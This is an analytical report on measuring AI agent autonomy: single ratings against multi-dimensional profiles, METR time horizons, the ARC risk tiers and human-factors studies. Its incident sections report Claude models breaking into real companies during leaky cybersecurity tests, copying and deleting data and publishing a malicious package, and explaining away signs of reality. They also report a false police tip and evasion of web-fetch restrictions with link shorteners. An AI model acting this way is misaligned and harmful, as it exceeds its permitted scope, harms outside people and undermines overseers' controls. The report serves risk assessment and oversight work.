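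Suppose an analyst measures autonomy by averaging the share of sessions with full automatic approval and the share of turns without an interruption. The score rises from 57.5% for newer users (20% and 95%) to 65.5% for experienced ones (40% and 91%). The analyst could equally well replace the second measure with the share of sessions without an interruption. If every session has ten turns and interruptions are independent, that share is 60% for newer users and 39% for experienced ones. The average is then 40% for newer users and 39.5% for experienced ones, so the score no longer rises, even though the underlying behavior is unchanged.

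A low interruption rate is also hard to interpret by itself. Users who review every action before it runs can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Users who have stopped paying attention don't interrupt either. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may be changing a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

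These figures also do not establish that the indicators are correlated within sessions. Both rise with experience, but the interruptions could come mostly from sessions without automatic approval.

The tool calls give some evidence that different kinds of independence rise together. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, however, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which brings the user back sooner. A complex task also doesn't necessarily give the agent more goal latitude, since the user can specify it precisely.

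Anthropic also had Claude rate each tool call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, then averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The autonomy rating is Claude's general judgement of how independently an agent is acting, with no fixed criteria for each level. Because this rating merges the dimensions into one number, it can't show how closely they are related.

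### Measures that track capability

Some researchers measure autonomy by the difficulty of the work an agent can finish. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, break recorded runs into steps and count the smallest meaningful steps in a task as its complexity, k. An agent's autonomy level is then

autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

where SR(k) is its success rate on tasks of complexity k and H is a chosen threshold. For example, an agent that succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 85% of two-step tasks and 70% of three-step tasks is at level 2 if the threshold is 80%, but at level 3 if it is 60%.

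The formula takes the highest complexity that passes, even if an easier group of tasks fails. If the same agent also succeeded on 82% of six-step tasks, the 80% threshold would put it at level 6 despite its trouble with three-step tasks. This could matter in practice, because Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information or coordinate with others particularly on simpler tasks. To check the complexity measure, they had a language model compare tasks at adjacent levels, and it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

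Wang and colleagues accurately call their measure a capability boundary. An agent's level stays the same whether a company makes it request approval for every action or gives it access to the payroll system and lets it run all night.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate this time for each task in a set, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI agent on each task six times and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

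Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest.

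In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Describing capability may therefore also take more than one number.

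Hours have equal steps and a true zero, but the difficulty they stand for may not. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also depend on how researchers treat the times humans took on the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

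METR explicitly rejects reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of unattended work, and notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't depend on what a user allows. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, but Anthropic found that only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The two figures measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but Anthropic takes them, together with other evidence, as a sign that people grant models less independence than the models could handle.

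Capability could still make the dimensions rise together, if people respond to better models by granting wider access, requiring fewer approvals and allowing longer runs all at once. Anthropic's data suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly across model releases, which fits a gradual change in users' habits or in the product.

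### What a proper test would need

Neither the index nor Anthropic's study rates agents separately on all five dimensions. Testing whether the dimensions rise together would require such ratings for many deployments, including simple ones. The raters would also have to agree on what to measure, since Lassiter and Bent report that no standard repository of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics existed before their own. Some partial data exist, such as Anthropic's record of who made the planning decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions, which is a rough guide to goal latitude.

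Several people should rate each deployment independently, because random errors in ratings make correlations look weaker. If 60% of the variation in each set of ratings is real and the rest is random error, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as 0.54. Correlations can also look too strong, because a rater who thinks of an agent as "very autonomous" may give it high grades on every dimension. It would help to have different people rate different dimensions.

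An analyst could then calculate rank correlations, which use only the order of the grades, or run a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that explain the correlations. In principal component analysis, a related method, if every pair of the five dimensions has the same positive correlation r, the best single summary accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation, or 60% when r is 0.5 and 92% when r is 0.9. If access and permissions rose together, but separately from duration and fallback responsibility, two numbers might describe the agents much better than one.

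Thirty agents would be too few for a precise answer. A correlation of 0.5 among 30 independent cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73, while among 200 cases it runs from 0.39 to 0.60. The products in the index also aren't fully independent, since almost all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. The analyst would also have to measure capability separately, to see whether the dimensions still rise together when the models are equally capable. A later sample could give a different result, because operators can change most of these settings at any time.

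## How can a single autonomy rating mislead a risk assessment?

A risk assessor who has to approve an agent this week can't wait for a study of how the dimensions correlate. An assessor who relies on one autonomy rating can go wrong in several ways:

- Two agents have the same rating but could do very different amounts of damage.
- The rating is an average that hides one extreme dimension.
- The rating assumes limits that the deployment doesn't have.
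- Someone changes the agent's configuration after rating it.
- Someone rates one agent, but a group of agents acts.

An autonomy profile prevents some of these mistakes, but it doesn't help if the assessor fills it in from a false assumption. Assessors also can't tell how the model will behave from any rating of an agent's settings.

### Two agents at level 3

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, use an autonomy level as one input among several. Their framework helps organisations sort the agents they build into three risk tiers. An assessor chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five levels, then scores the agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions. The tier follows from these rules:

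- Tier 3 (high risk): any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at level 5.
- Tier 2 (medium risk): the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 1 (low risk): every dimension scores 1.

Levels 3 and 4 can also move a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Tier 1 agents need basics such as documentation and logs. Tier 2 adds controls such as an off-switch and closer monitoring, and Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and sometimes board approval.

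Liu and colleagues score seven typical kinds of agent and place two of them at level 3. One calls outside services while a person watches and can step in. The other handles transactions such as purchases and payments.

| Dimension | Tool-using agent | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of human supervision | 2 | 2 |
| Scope of its decisions | 2 | 1 |
| Actions that trigger further actions | 2 | 1 |
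| Authority to act | 2 | 1 |
| Systems it can reach | 3 | 1 |
| Number of people it could harm | 2 | 1 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of undoing its actions | 2 | 1 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of its data | 2 | 2 |
| Harm from combining data | 2 | 1 |
| Ways for data to leave | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2.08** | **1.25** |
| **Tier** | **3** | **2** |

The tool-using agent scores at least as high as the transaction agent on every measure and higher on at least one, and its two scores of 3 put it in Tier 3. The autonomy level can't distinguish the two agents because it records only the user's role, which is the same for both.

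However, the transaction agent's score of 1 for authority to act is doubtful, because the framework reserves that score for agents that only read or advise. An agent that can carry out transactions in full should get 3, which would also put it in Tier 3. The scores fit an agent that researches purchases and leaves the payment to a person. Such an agent could still be at level 3, as Gemini Deep Research is on Feng and colleagues' list, so the example works if this agent replaces the transaction agent.

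A profile would have helped here, since the tool-using agent has a much wider action scope. But risk also depends on factors other than autonomy. Liu and colleagues put a decision support system, which only advises people, at level 1 or 2. Yet it falls in Tier 3, above the level 3 transaction agent, because some of these systems handle regulated data such as medical records. An assessor using the five dimensions of autonomy would still have to add data sensitivity.

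The autonomy level has little influence on the tier in these examples. Only level 5 is enough by itself to put an agent in Tier 3, and both kinds of agent at that level also score 3 on four dimensions.

### One extreme score in a low average

The decision support system averages 1.42 across the twelve dimensions. If the average alone decided the risk tier and medium risk started at 1.5, the system would count as low risk despite its access to regulated data.

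Liu and colleagues prevent this by letting any score of 3 decide the tier. They also use the average to help separate low from medium risk, but under their rules it never changes the result, because any agent that averages 1.5 or more must have at least one 2 or 3, which already takes it out of Tier 1.

Setting an agent's tier by its highest score makes the lowest tier hard to reach. Of the seven kinds of agent, four are in Tier 3, three are in Tier 2 and none are in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a developer types is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code, although Liu and colleagues elsewhere expect such tools to be in Tier 1.

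They acknowledge that strict tiers may discourage useful products, such as ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which they credit with large efficiency gains despite its risks. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That is a good reason not to average the scores, but a company with most of its agents in Tier 3 still needs the separate scores to decide which agents to examine first.

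### Four tests that were not sealed off

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of data. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in the three incidents Anthropic had found by July, neither the company nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew of the error.

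| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abandon the task | Mostly described them as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
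| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it | Explained them away |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

The testers thought the agents' action scope ended at a simulated network, but it included the public internet. They meant each agent to work alone without approvals, and each did so for roughly 10 to 34 hours. None pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise. The runs fit level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale whether the internet connection was open or closed.

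Feng and colleagues suggest allowing level 5 autonomy in sealed environments. An assessor who followed this suggestion could have assigned the correct level and still approved a dangerous test, because this environment wasn't sealed.

A profile based on the test's design would have been wrong too. It would have recorded a narrow action scope, just as the prompts told the models they were offline. Someone had to try to reach the internet from inside the test to find the error, and Anthropic lists careful checks of every connection among the measures that could have helped. A profile still has an entry for the systems an agent can reach, which may lead an assessor to check them. Hsu and colleagues' evidence rating would have been the lowest, because nobody had tested whether the models were offline.

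A cautious rule based on one level could also have helped. ARC puts every level 5 agent in Tier 3, which calls for continuous monitoring even if the assessor believes the agent can't reach anything important. Anthropic named real-time monitoring as another measure that could have exposed the problem sooner. A more detailed assessment might have done harm if it had persuaded the testers that a sealed environment needed less monitoring.

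### The models' conduct

The open connection let the models reach real systems, but it does not explain why they attacked them. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It revised this view in September, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had recklessly taken harmful actions to complete their task.

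The evidence is most extensive for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When given stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, much as before.

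The early version of Opus 4.6 behaved differently but also failed to question its authority. According to SecurityWeek, it repeatedly tried to give up once it realised it couldn't reach its target. It raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated organisation in only 1% of its reasoning.

Clearer limits might have changed what the models did, since none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. In further replays, Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when this was the latest message, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the message. An entry in an assessor's profile has no effect on the agent unless someone enforces it in software or tells the model about it.

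Models with the same profile can also differ in how often they cause harm. Anthropic built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The access, approval rules and task were the same, so the difference came from the models. The rates may differ on the real internet, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

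In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute would have learned nothing new from a correct entry for action scope, because it already knew what the model could reach. The entry could have led to a different decision only if the institute had judged that access too risky. Internet access is no longer standard in its cybersecurity tests.

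### A false tip to the police

A gap in an agent's instructions can also lead an assessor to misjudge its permissions. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description in the area, although the site described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

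Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police later found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

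An autonomy level would not have exposed the gap, because an agent whose steps nobody approves is at the same level whether it only reads web pages or also submits forms. A profile would have recorded that the agent could reach the public web, submit forms without asking, and choose its own tasks. That combination should worry an assessor, because nobody knows in advance which forms the agent will find or what it will decide to do with them.

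But a profile would expose the gap only if the rater listed the right actions. A rater who listed "submit a form on another organisation's website" would have had to mark it as allowed, while one who copied the categories from Anthropic's instructions would have missed it. It is safer to list the permitted actions and block everything else, because this also blocks actions nobody thought of.

The case also shows why an assessor should ask who will notice a mistake. The agent submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". A limit on how long the agent could run would not have shortened this delay, because the harm was done once Claude submitted the form. An entry for fallback responsibility might have revealed that nobody was checking submissions, if the assessor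 had tested it rather than just named a responsible team.

Claude's conduct also contributed. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample text for the task and was not trying to mislead anyone, but the reported instructions did not call for invented witness testimony. A rating of the agent's permissions could show only that it was able to send such a tip, not that it was likely to.

Some agents also get around limits that an assessor might record as effective. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that used link-shortening services to evade restrictions in their web-fetching tool. A profile that assumed those restrictions worked would have understated the models' action scope. Anthropic considers these cases, including the police tip, much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents, but it has turned off live internet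 access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This limits what the agents can reach without relying on the models to behave better.

### Changes after the rating

A correct rating can become wrong when a company changes the agent. Liu and colleagues describe a knowledge assistant that uses internal documents to answer questions. It is at level 1 or 2 because a user directs it, and in Tier 2 because it remembers the current session and may see confidential documents.

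Suppose the company later lets the assistant remember users between sessions and connects it to regulated data. Its scores for memory and data sensitivity rise from 2 to 3, which moves it to Tier 3. The user still directs every request, so the autonomy level doesn't change. An assessor who checked only that level, even every week, would see no reason to add controls.

A profile would register the new data source under action scope, but none of the five dimensions covers memory. Someone also has to update the profile. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework captures an agent at one moment, and they advise reassessing the agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment change. Reassessment depends on the people who make a change recognising that it matters and telling the assessor.

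More detailed ratings need more frequent updates. If each of twelve scores had an independent 3% chance of changing in a given month, there would be a 31% chance that at least one was out of date by the end of it. A single level changes less often, but partly because it doesn't reflect every change that affects risk. Companies can reduce the work by having software compare an agent's current tools and data sources with those in its profile and alert the assessor to any difference. Hsu and colleagues' expiry dates are a simpler safeguard, but a dangerous change soon after a review could go unnoticed until the next one.

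### One agent rated, several agents acting

Accurate ratings of individual agents can leave out a risk that arises when the agents interact. Suppose a company has one agent that looks for contradictions in its staff handbook and opens a ticket for each, and another that edits the handbook to close the tickets. Each agent makes small changes inside one internal system, so an assessor puts both in Tier 2.

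If each edit creates an average of 0.9 new contradictions, the work eventually stops, but at an average of 1.1, the number of tickets grows by 10% each round. At one round every half hour, ten tickets become about 970 in a day, and by then the second agent has rewritten much of the handbook. Neither agent's autonomy level, access or approval rules changed, and neither agent could have caused this alone.

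ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member. This rule works when one member is the main danger, for example when an agent with access to payments takes instructions from a harmless-looking assistant. It fails for the handbook agents. Each is in Tier 2, so the rule puts the pair in Tier 2, but if the assessor scored them as one system, that system would get a 3 for running in a continuous loop and be placed in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues plan to expand their treatment of multi-agent systems.

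Profiles of the individual agents would not show the loop either. The assessor needs a profile of the whole group that also records which agents can send each other work and what stops the exchange. To make that record, the assessor has to observe the agents as well as check their design, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

A group of agents is even harder to rate when they belong to different organisations. If one company's agent wrote the tickets and a supplier's agent made the edits, each firm could assess its own agent correctly without examining the loop. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions across such boundaries can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The two firms would have to agree on who monitors the exchange and who has the authority to stop it.

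## Does one degree-of-automation score predict how human supervisors perform?

A single rating could predict how well people supervise an agent even if it misses much of what makes the agent risky. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested one such rating, the degree of automation, since the early 1990s in tasks such as flying aircraft and running industrial plants. It ranks a system higher the more of a task the machine handles and the later the stages it handles. These experiments are the best support for ranking automated systems on a single scale.

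### Four stages and one rank

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels are mainly about who chooses an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out that a machine can also help before and after that choice. They divided automation into four stages, each with its own level, from manual to fully automatic.

| Stage | What the machine does | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information acquisition | Gathers and filters information | Alerts staff to abnormal symptoms |
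| 2. Information analysis | Combines it into an assessment | Diagnoses the patient |
| 3. Action selection | Recommends or chooses an action | Recommends a treatment |
| 4. Action implementation | Carries out the action | Delivers a drug through a pump |

A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to a doctor, or have a doctor make the diagnosis and a machine choose the treatment.

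The degree of automation combines these four levels into one rank. If everything else is equal, a system has a higher degree if it works at a higher level within a stage, at a later stage, or at higher levels across more stages. This can rank two systems even when neither profile dominates the other. For example, it ranks a machine that only chooses treatments above one that only makes diagnoses.

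These rules still can't rank some pairs of systems. One system might make the whole diagnosis and stop there, while another leaves the diagnosis to a doctor and then offers a few possible treatments. The first works at a higher level, but the second works at a later stage. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, who used the rules in a 2014 meta-analysis, accepted that ranking such a pair would require measuring stages and levels on an interval or ratio scale, which they doubted was possible.

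### Eighteen experiments

The meta-analysis tested whether more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. In their example, surgeons with a more automated navigation aid should work faster and more accurately, but do worse if it breaks down.

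Onnasch and her co-authors found 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they gave manual work a rank of 0 and numbered the automated conditions upwards from 1. They also ranked the conditions by result, giving two conditions the same rank if they didn't differ significantly. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which without ties is

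tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if they are reversed. Suppose people do best with the highest of three degrees of automation, and the other two don't differ significantly. Two pairs agree and one is tied, so the usual correction for ties gives 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. Tau is the same whether the best condition improved performance by 5% or 50%, so it measures how well the rankings agree, not how much automation affects performance.

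The overall result for each outcome is a plain average, in which every experiment counts equally.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Below 0.001 |
| Performance on other tasks while automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload, as rated by the person | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
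| Performance by hand after automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what the system is doing and what will happen next. The meta-analysis measured it partly with questions and partly by counting mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the machine.

The firmest result is the benefit while automation works, where tau was positive in 12 of 16 experiments. The drawbacks are less certain. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four. For workload, the published p-value is 0.056, but the published test statistic (t = −1.28 across 12 experiments) gives the 0.11 in the table, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-value suggests. In two experiments, workload even rose strongly with more automation.

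The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that helps with information (stages 1 and 2) to automation that helps choose or carry out actions (stages 3 and 4). Average tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The proposed explanation is that people keep better track of a system when they choose the actions themselves. But the published results include performance after a failure for only two of the six experiments, both by members of the meta-analysis team. A tau close to −1 from two experiments is a reason to look for a threshold between stages 2 and 3, but it doesn't establish that there is one.

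### Ranks from different experiments

The meta-analysis shows that more automation often has consistent effects within one experiment, but not that systems from different experiments share a scale. An aviation experiment might compare a warning (stage 1) with a diagnosis (stage 2), while a factory experiment might compare a recommendation (stage 3) with automatic action (stage 4). Each experiment would rank its two conditions 1 and 2, so the factory's rank 1 would be at a later stage than the aircraft's rank 2.

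Suppose the pilots handle 80% of problems correctly with the warning and 90% with the diagnosis, and the factory workers handle 50% with the recommendation and 60% with automatic action. More automation helped in both experiments, so each has a tau of 1. But if we rank all four systems together by stage, the later-stage system does better in only two of the six pairs, and tau is −0.33. The factory's problems may have been harder, which is why the researchers compared conditions only within each experiment.

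An engineer choosing between two versions of the same aid can therefore use these results more confidently than a buyer comparing aids for different jobs. The results also don't help when one aid has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage. The degree of automation can't order such pairs, and none of the 18 experiments included such a comparison.

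### A test with nuclear plant operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four experiments used other people, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. In one of those four, more automation improved performance while the automation was working. In another it reduced performance, and in the other two it had no significant effect. These experiments were often small, though. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley noted in 2024 that one had six participants and another had three per condition.

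In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the lumberjack effect among licensed operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the work of a whole control room. Eight crews used a computerised system for following operating procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation, in random order.

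Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open. A further fault then made the plant depend on the relief system, and the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the valves again. The crew was supposed to close a backup valve before the plant lost too much coolant.

The researchers measured response time, task performance and workload. To measure situation awareness, they asked operators after each scenario how important various plant readings had been, and compared their answers with experts' answers.

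Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in the scores. The researchers found no significant effect on workload, response time or task performance, but the operators reported more trouble keeping up with the system as automation increased. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the degree of automation accounted for 20% of the variation in ratings of this difficulty and 41% in ratings of how well the operators and the automation cooperated.

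### What the test can rule out

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't properly tested the lumberjack effect, because the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. A system that helps people deal with faults may well help more when it is more automated, as long as it doesn't fail itself. They also objected that the experiment didn't measure performance under normal conditions, which is needed as a comparison to test for the predicted trade-off.

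Wickens and colleagues raised a persuasive objection to the situation awareness measure. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. High scores might therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant, especially since the operators answered after the scenario ended. Wickens and colleagues also thought the operators' own reports deserved more weight, because those reports were about the problem the model predicts.

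The experiment also had low statistical power. With eight crews, a simple paired comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect that still mattered for safety.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect less likely in these scenarios, but a high p-value does not measure the evidence for no effect.

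In 2024, the psychologist Shayne Loft proposed using Bayes factors to measure how strongly data support the hypothesis of no effect. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means that the data are ten times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative. Loft agreed with Wickens and colleagues about the situation awareness measure and the value of the operators' reports. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that Bayesian results can depend on subjective starting assumptions, and that operators may have disliked the automation because it was unfamiliar.

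Endsley shared most of the objections but disagreed with the one about the valve, because automation in real accidents often keeps working while something it depends on has failed. If such cases count as automation failures, the nuclear test is more relevant than Wickens and colleagues allowed. The test is still too small, and its measurements too uncertain, to refute the lumberjack effect, but it does show that results from students in simple simulations may not hold for expert crews.

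### Whether levels should be finer or fewer

This dispute followed a wider debate that began in 2018, when David Kaber defended levels of automation in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber wanted to describe each level in more detail, including its effects on performance, workload and situation awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. He summarises the replies in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019).

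Miller accepted that dividing a complex relationship into levels can reveal some causes of good or bad performance, but objected that it leaves out details designers need. For example, two delivery companies might each have a program that changes a driver's route unless a dispatcher vetoes it. In one company, the dispatcher can only accept or veto the change. In the other, the program displays the reason for the change, such as a flood, and the dispatcher can ask for a different detour. Both programs are at the same level of automation, even though only the second lets the dispatcher negotiate. Miller wanted designers to study the shared understanding that makes such negotiation possible.

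Wickens defended the degree of automation but thought that models of automation levels had to be both simplified and elaborated to explain sudden changes in how people respond. Endsley found levels useful as one variable in a broader model that also covers the interface and how people interact with the system. Naikar objected that levels describe who does a job but leave out who else could do it if conditions changed.

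Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detailed levels would predict performance better, because researchers had never gathered the large amounts of data such predictions need. They had also found it hard to assign levels. In a 1998 nuclear study, three specialists classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check these classifications against simulator records. They counted how often the plant's automatic devices acted, how long they ran and how much the operators did by hand, and combined these figures in several ways. They could not reproduce the specialists' classification, and they could justify almost any other by choosing a suitable formula.

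That result bears directly on whether a single scale can predict performance. In the controlled experiments, researchers decide which condition is more automated before they measure performance. In ordinary work, tasks and automation change together, so an observer may not be able to tell whether a busy hour was highly automated or just difficult.

### From control rooms to AI agents

A coding agent can also work at different stages. It might list failed tests, diagnose the bug, propose a fix or apply it. A developer who only watches the agent make fixes may know less about the code when the agent gets stuck than one who chose each fix. The meta-analysis's explanation, that choosing actions helps people keep track, makes this plausible, but the size of the effect could be very different for software.

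AI agents may also fail differently from the automation in the takeover experiments, which broke down completely and left the person to do its job. An agent can fail while continuing to work, as when Claude models attacked real companies during what they treated as an exercise. A supervisor has to notice such a failure before taking over, so the results on situation awareness are more relevant than those on manual performance. A supervisor who notices may still be unable to finish the job by hand, for instance if the agent wrote the code in a language they don't know.

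The degree of automation, like the single autonomy levels, doesn't measure what an agent can access or how long it runs unattended. The simulator crews were at their controls throughout, so their results can't predict how well people supervise an agent that runs overnight.

A degree-of-automation score also doesn't capture how two automated aids interact. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment in simulated air traffic control that examined lower and higher degrees of automation together. Having both could help if the higher-degree automation failed and the lower-degree automation stayed reliable, but could do harm if both failed. A company might pair its coding agent with a simpler program that highlights risky changes. If both rely on the same faulty model, the program could miss the agent's mistakes, and the lack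 of warnings could reassure the developer.

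## What is the case for keeping simple levels?

Within individual experiments, the degree of automation often predicted how well people performed, even though it doesn't cover what a system can access. Autonomy levels for AI agents could be useful despite similar gaps if they help people discuss agents and decide which ones to allow.

### Words that several professions can use

At ExxonMobil, lawyers, risk staff and governance staff review agents alongside engineers. Zheng and colleagues, who designed the company's levels of allowed autonomy, argue that such a group will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. They therefore wanted few levels, with clear meanings and an obvious order. They chose five and gave them nicknames, such as "hands on" (the lowest), "eyes on" (the middle) and "mind off" (the highest). A lawyer who has never seen an agent's code can tell from "eyes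 on" that someone is supposed to be watching the agent.

They also wanted the definitions to outlast particular models. A level defined as "a person supervises the work" would not need rewriting as models improve, unlike one defined by a benchmark score.

This advice comes from experience with the company's reviews. Zheng and colleagues have not compared five levels with three or ten, and they have not yet studied how reviewers' ratings vary. They accept that other organisations may need a different number of levels. They also rate capability on a second scale, so their argument supports using few levels on each scale more than it supports using only one scale.

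Shared words also need shared meanings. One company can train its staff to use one scale, but its suppliers may use others.

### Where to draw the line

Someone has to decide whether an agent may run, and the answer is yes or no however many dimensions autonomy has. A single scale makes it easy to set a rule for that decision. A committee using a five-level scale only has to choose the highest level it will allow. If it instead sets a separate maximum for each of five dimensions, each graded from 0 to 3, it has 1,024 possible rules to choose from. Its members may agree that an agent is too risky but disagree about which maximum to lower.

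But a company can set a threshold without an autonomy scale. The rule "No agent may change payment records without approval" also gives a yes-or-no answer, and it covers the specific action that worries the company. Even at ExxonMobil, reviewers use a separate risk questionnaire to decide whether a level is acceptable. Everyone can then use the level as shorthand for the decision.

### What an autonomy certificate would assure

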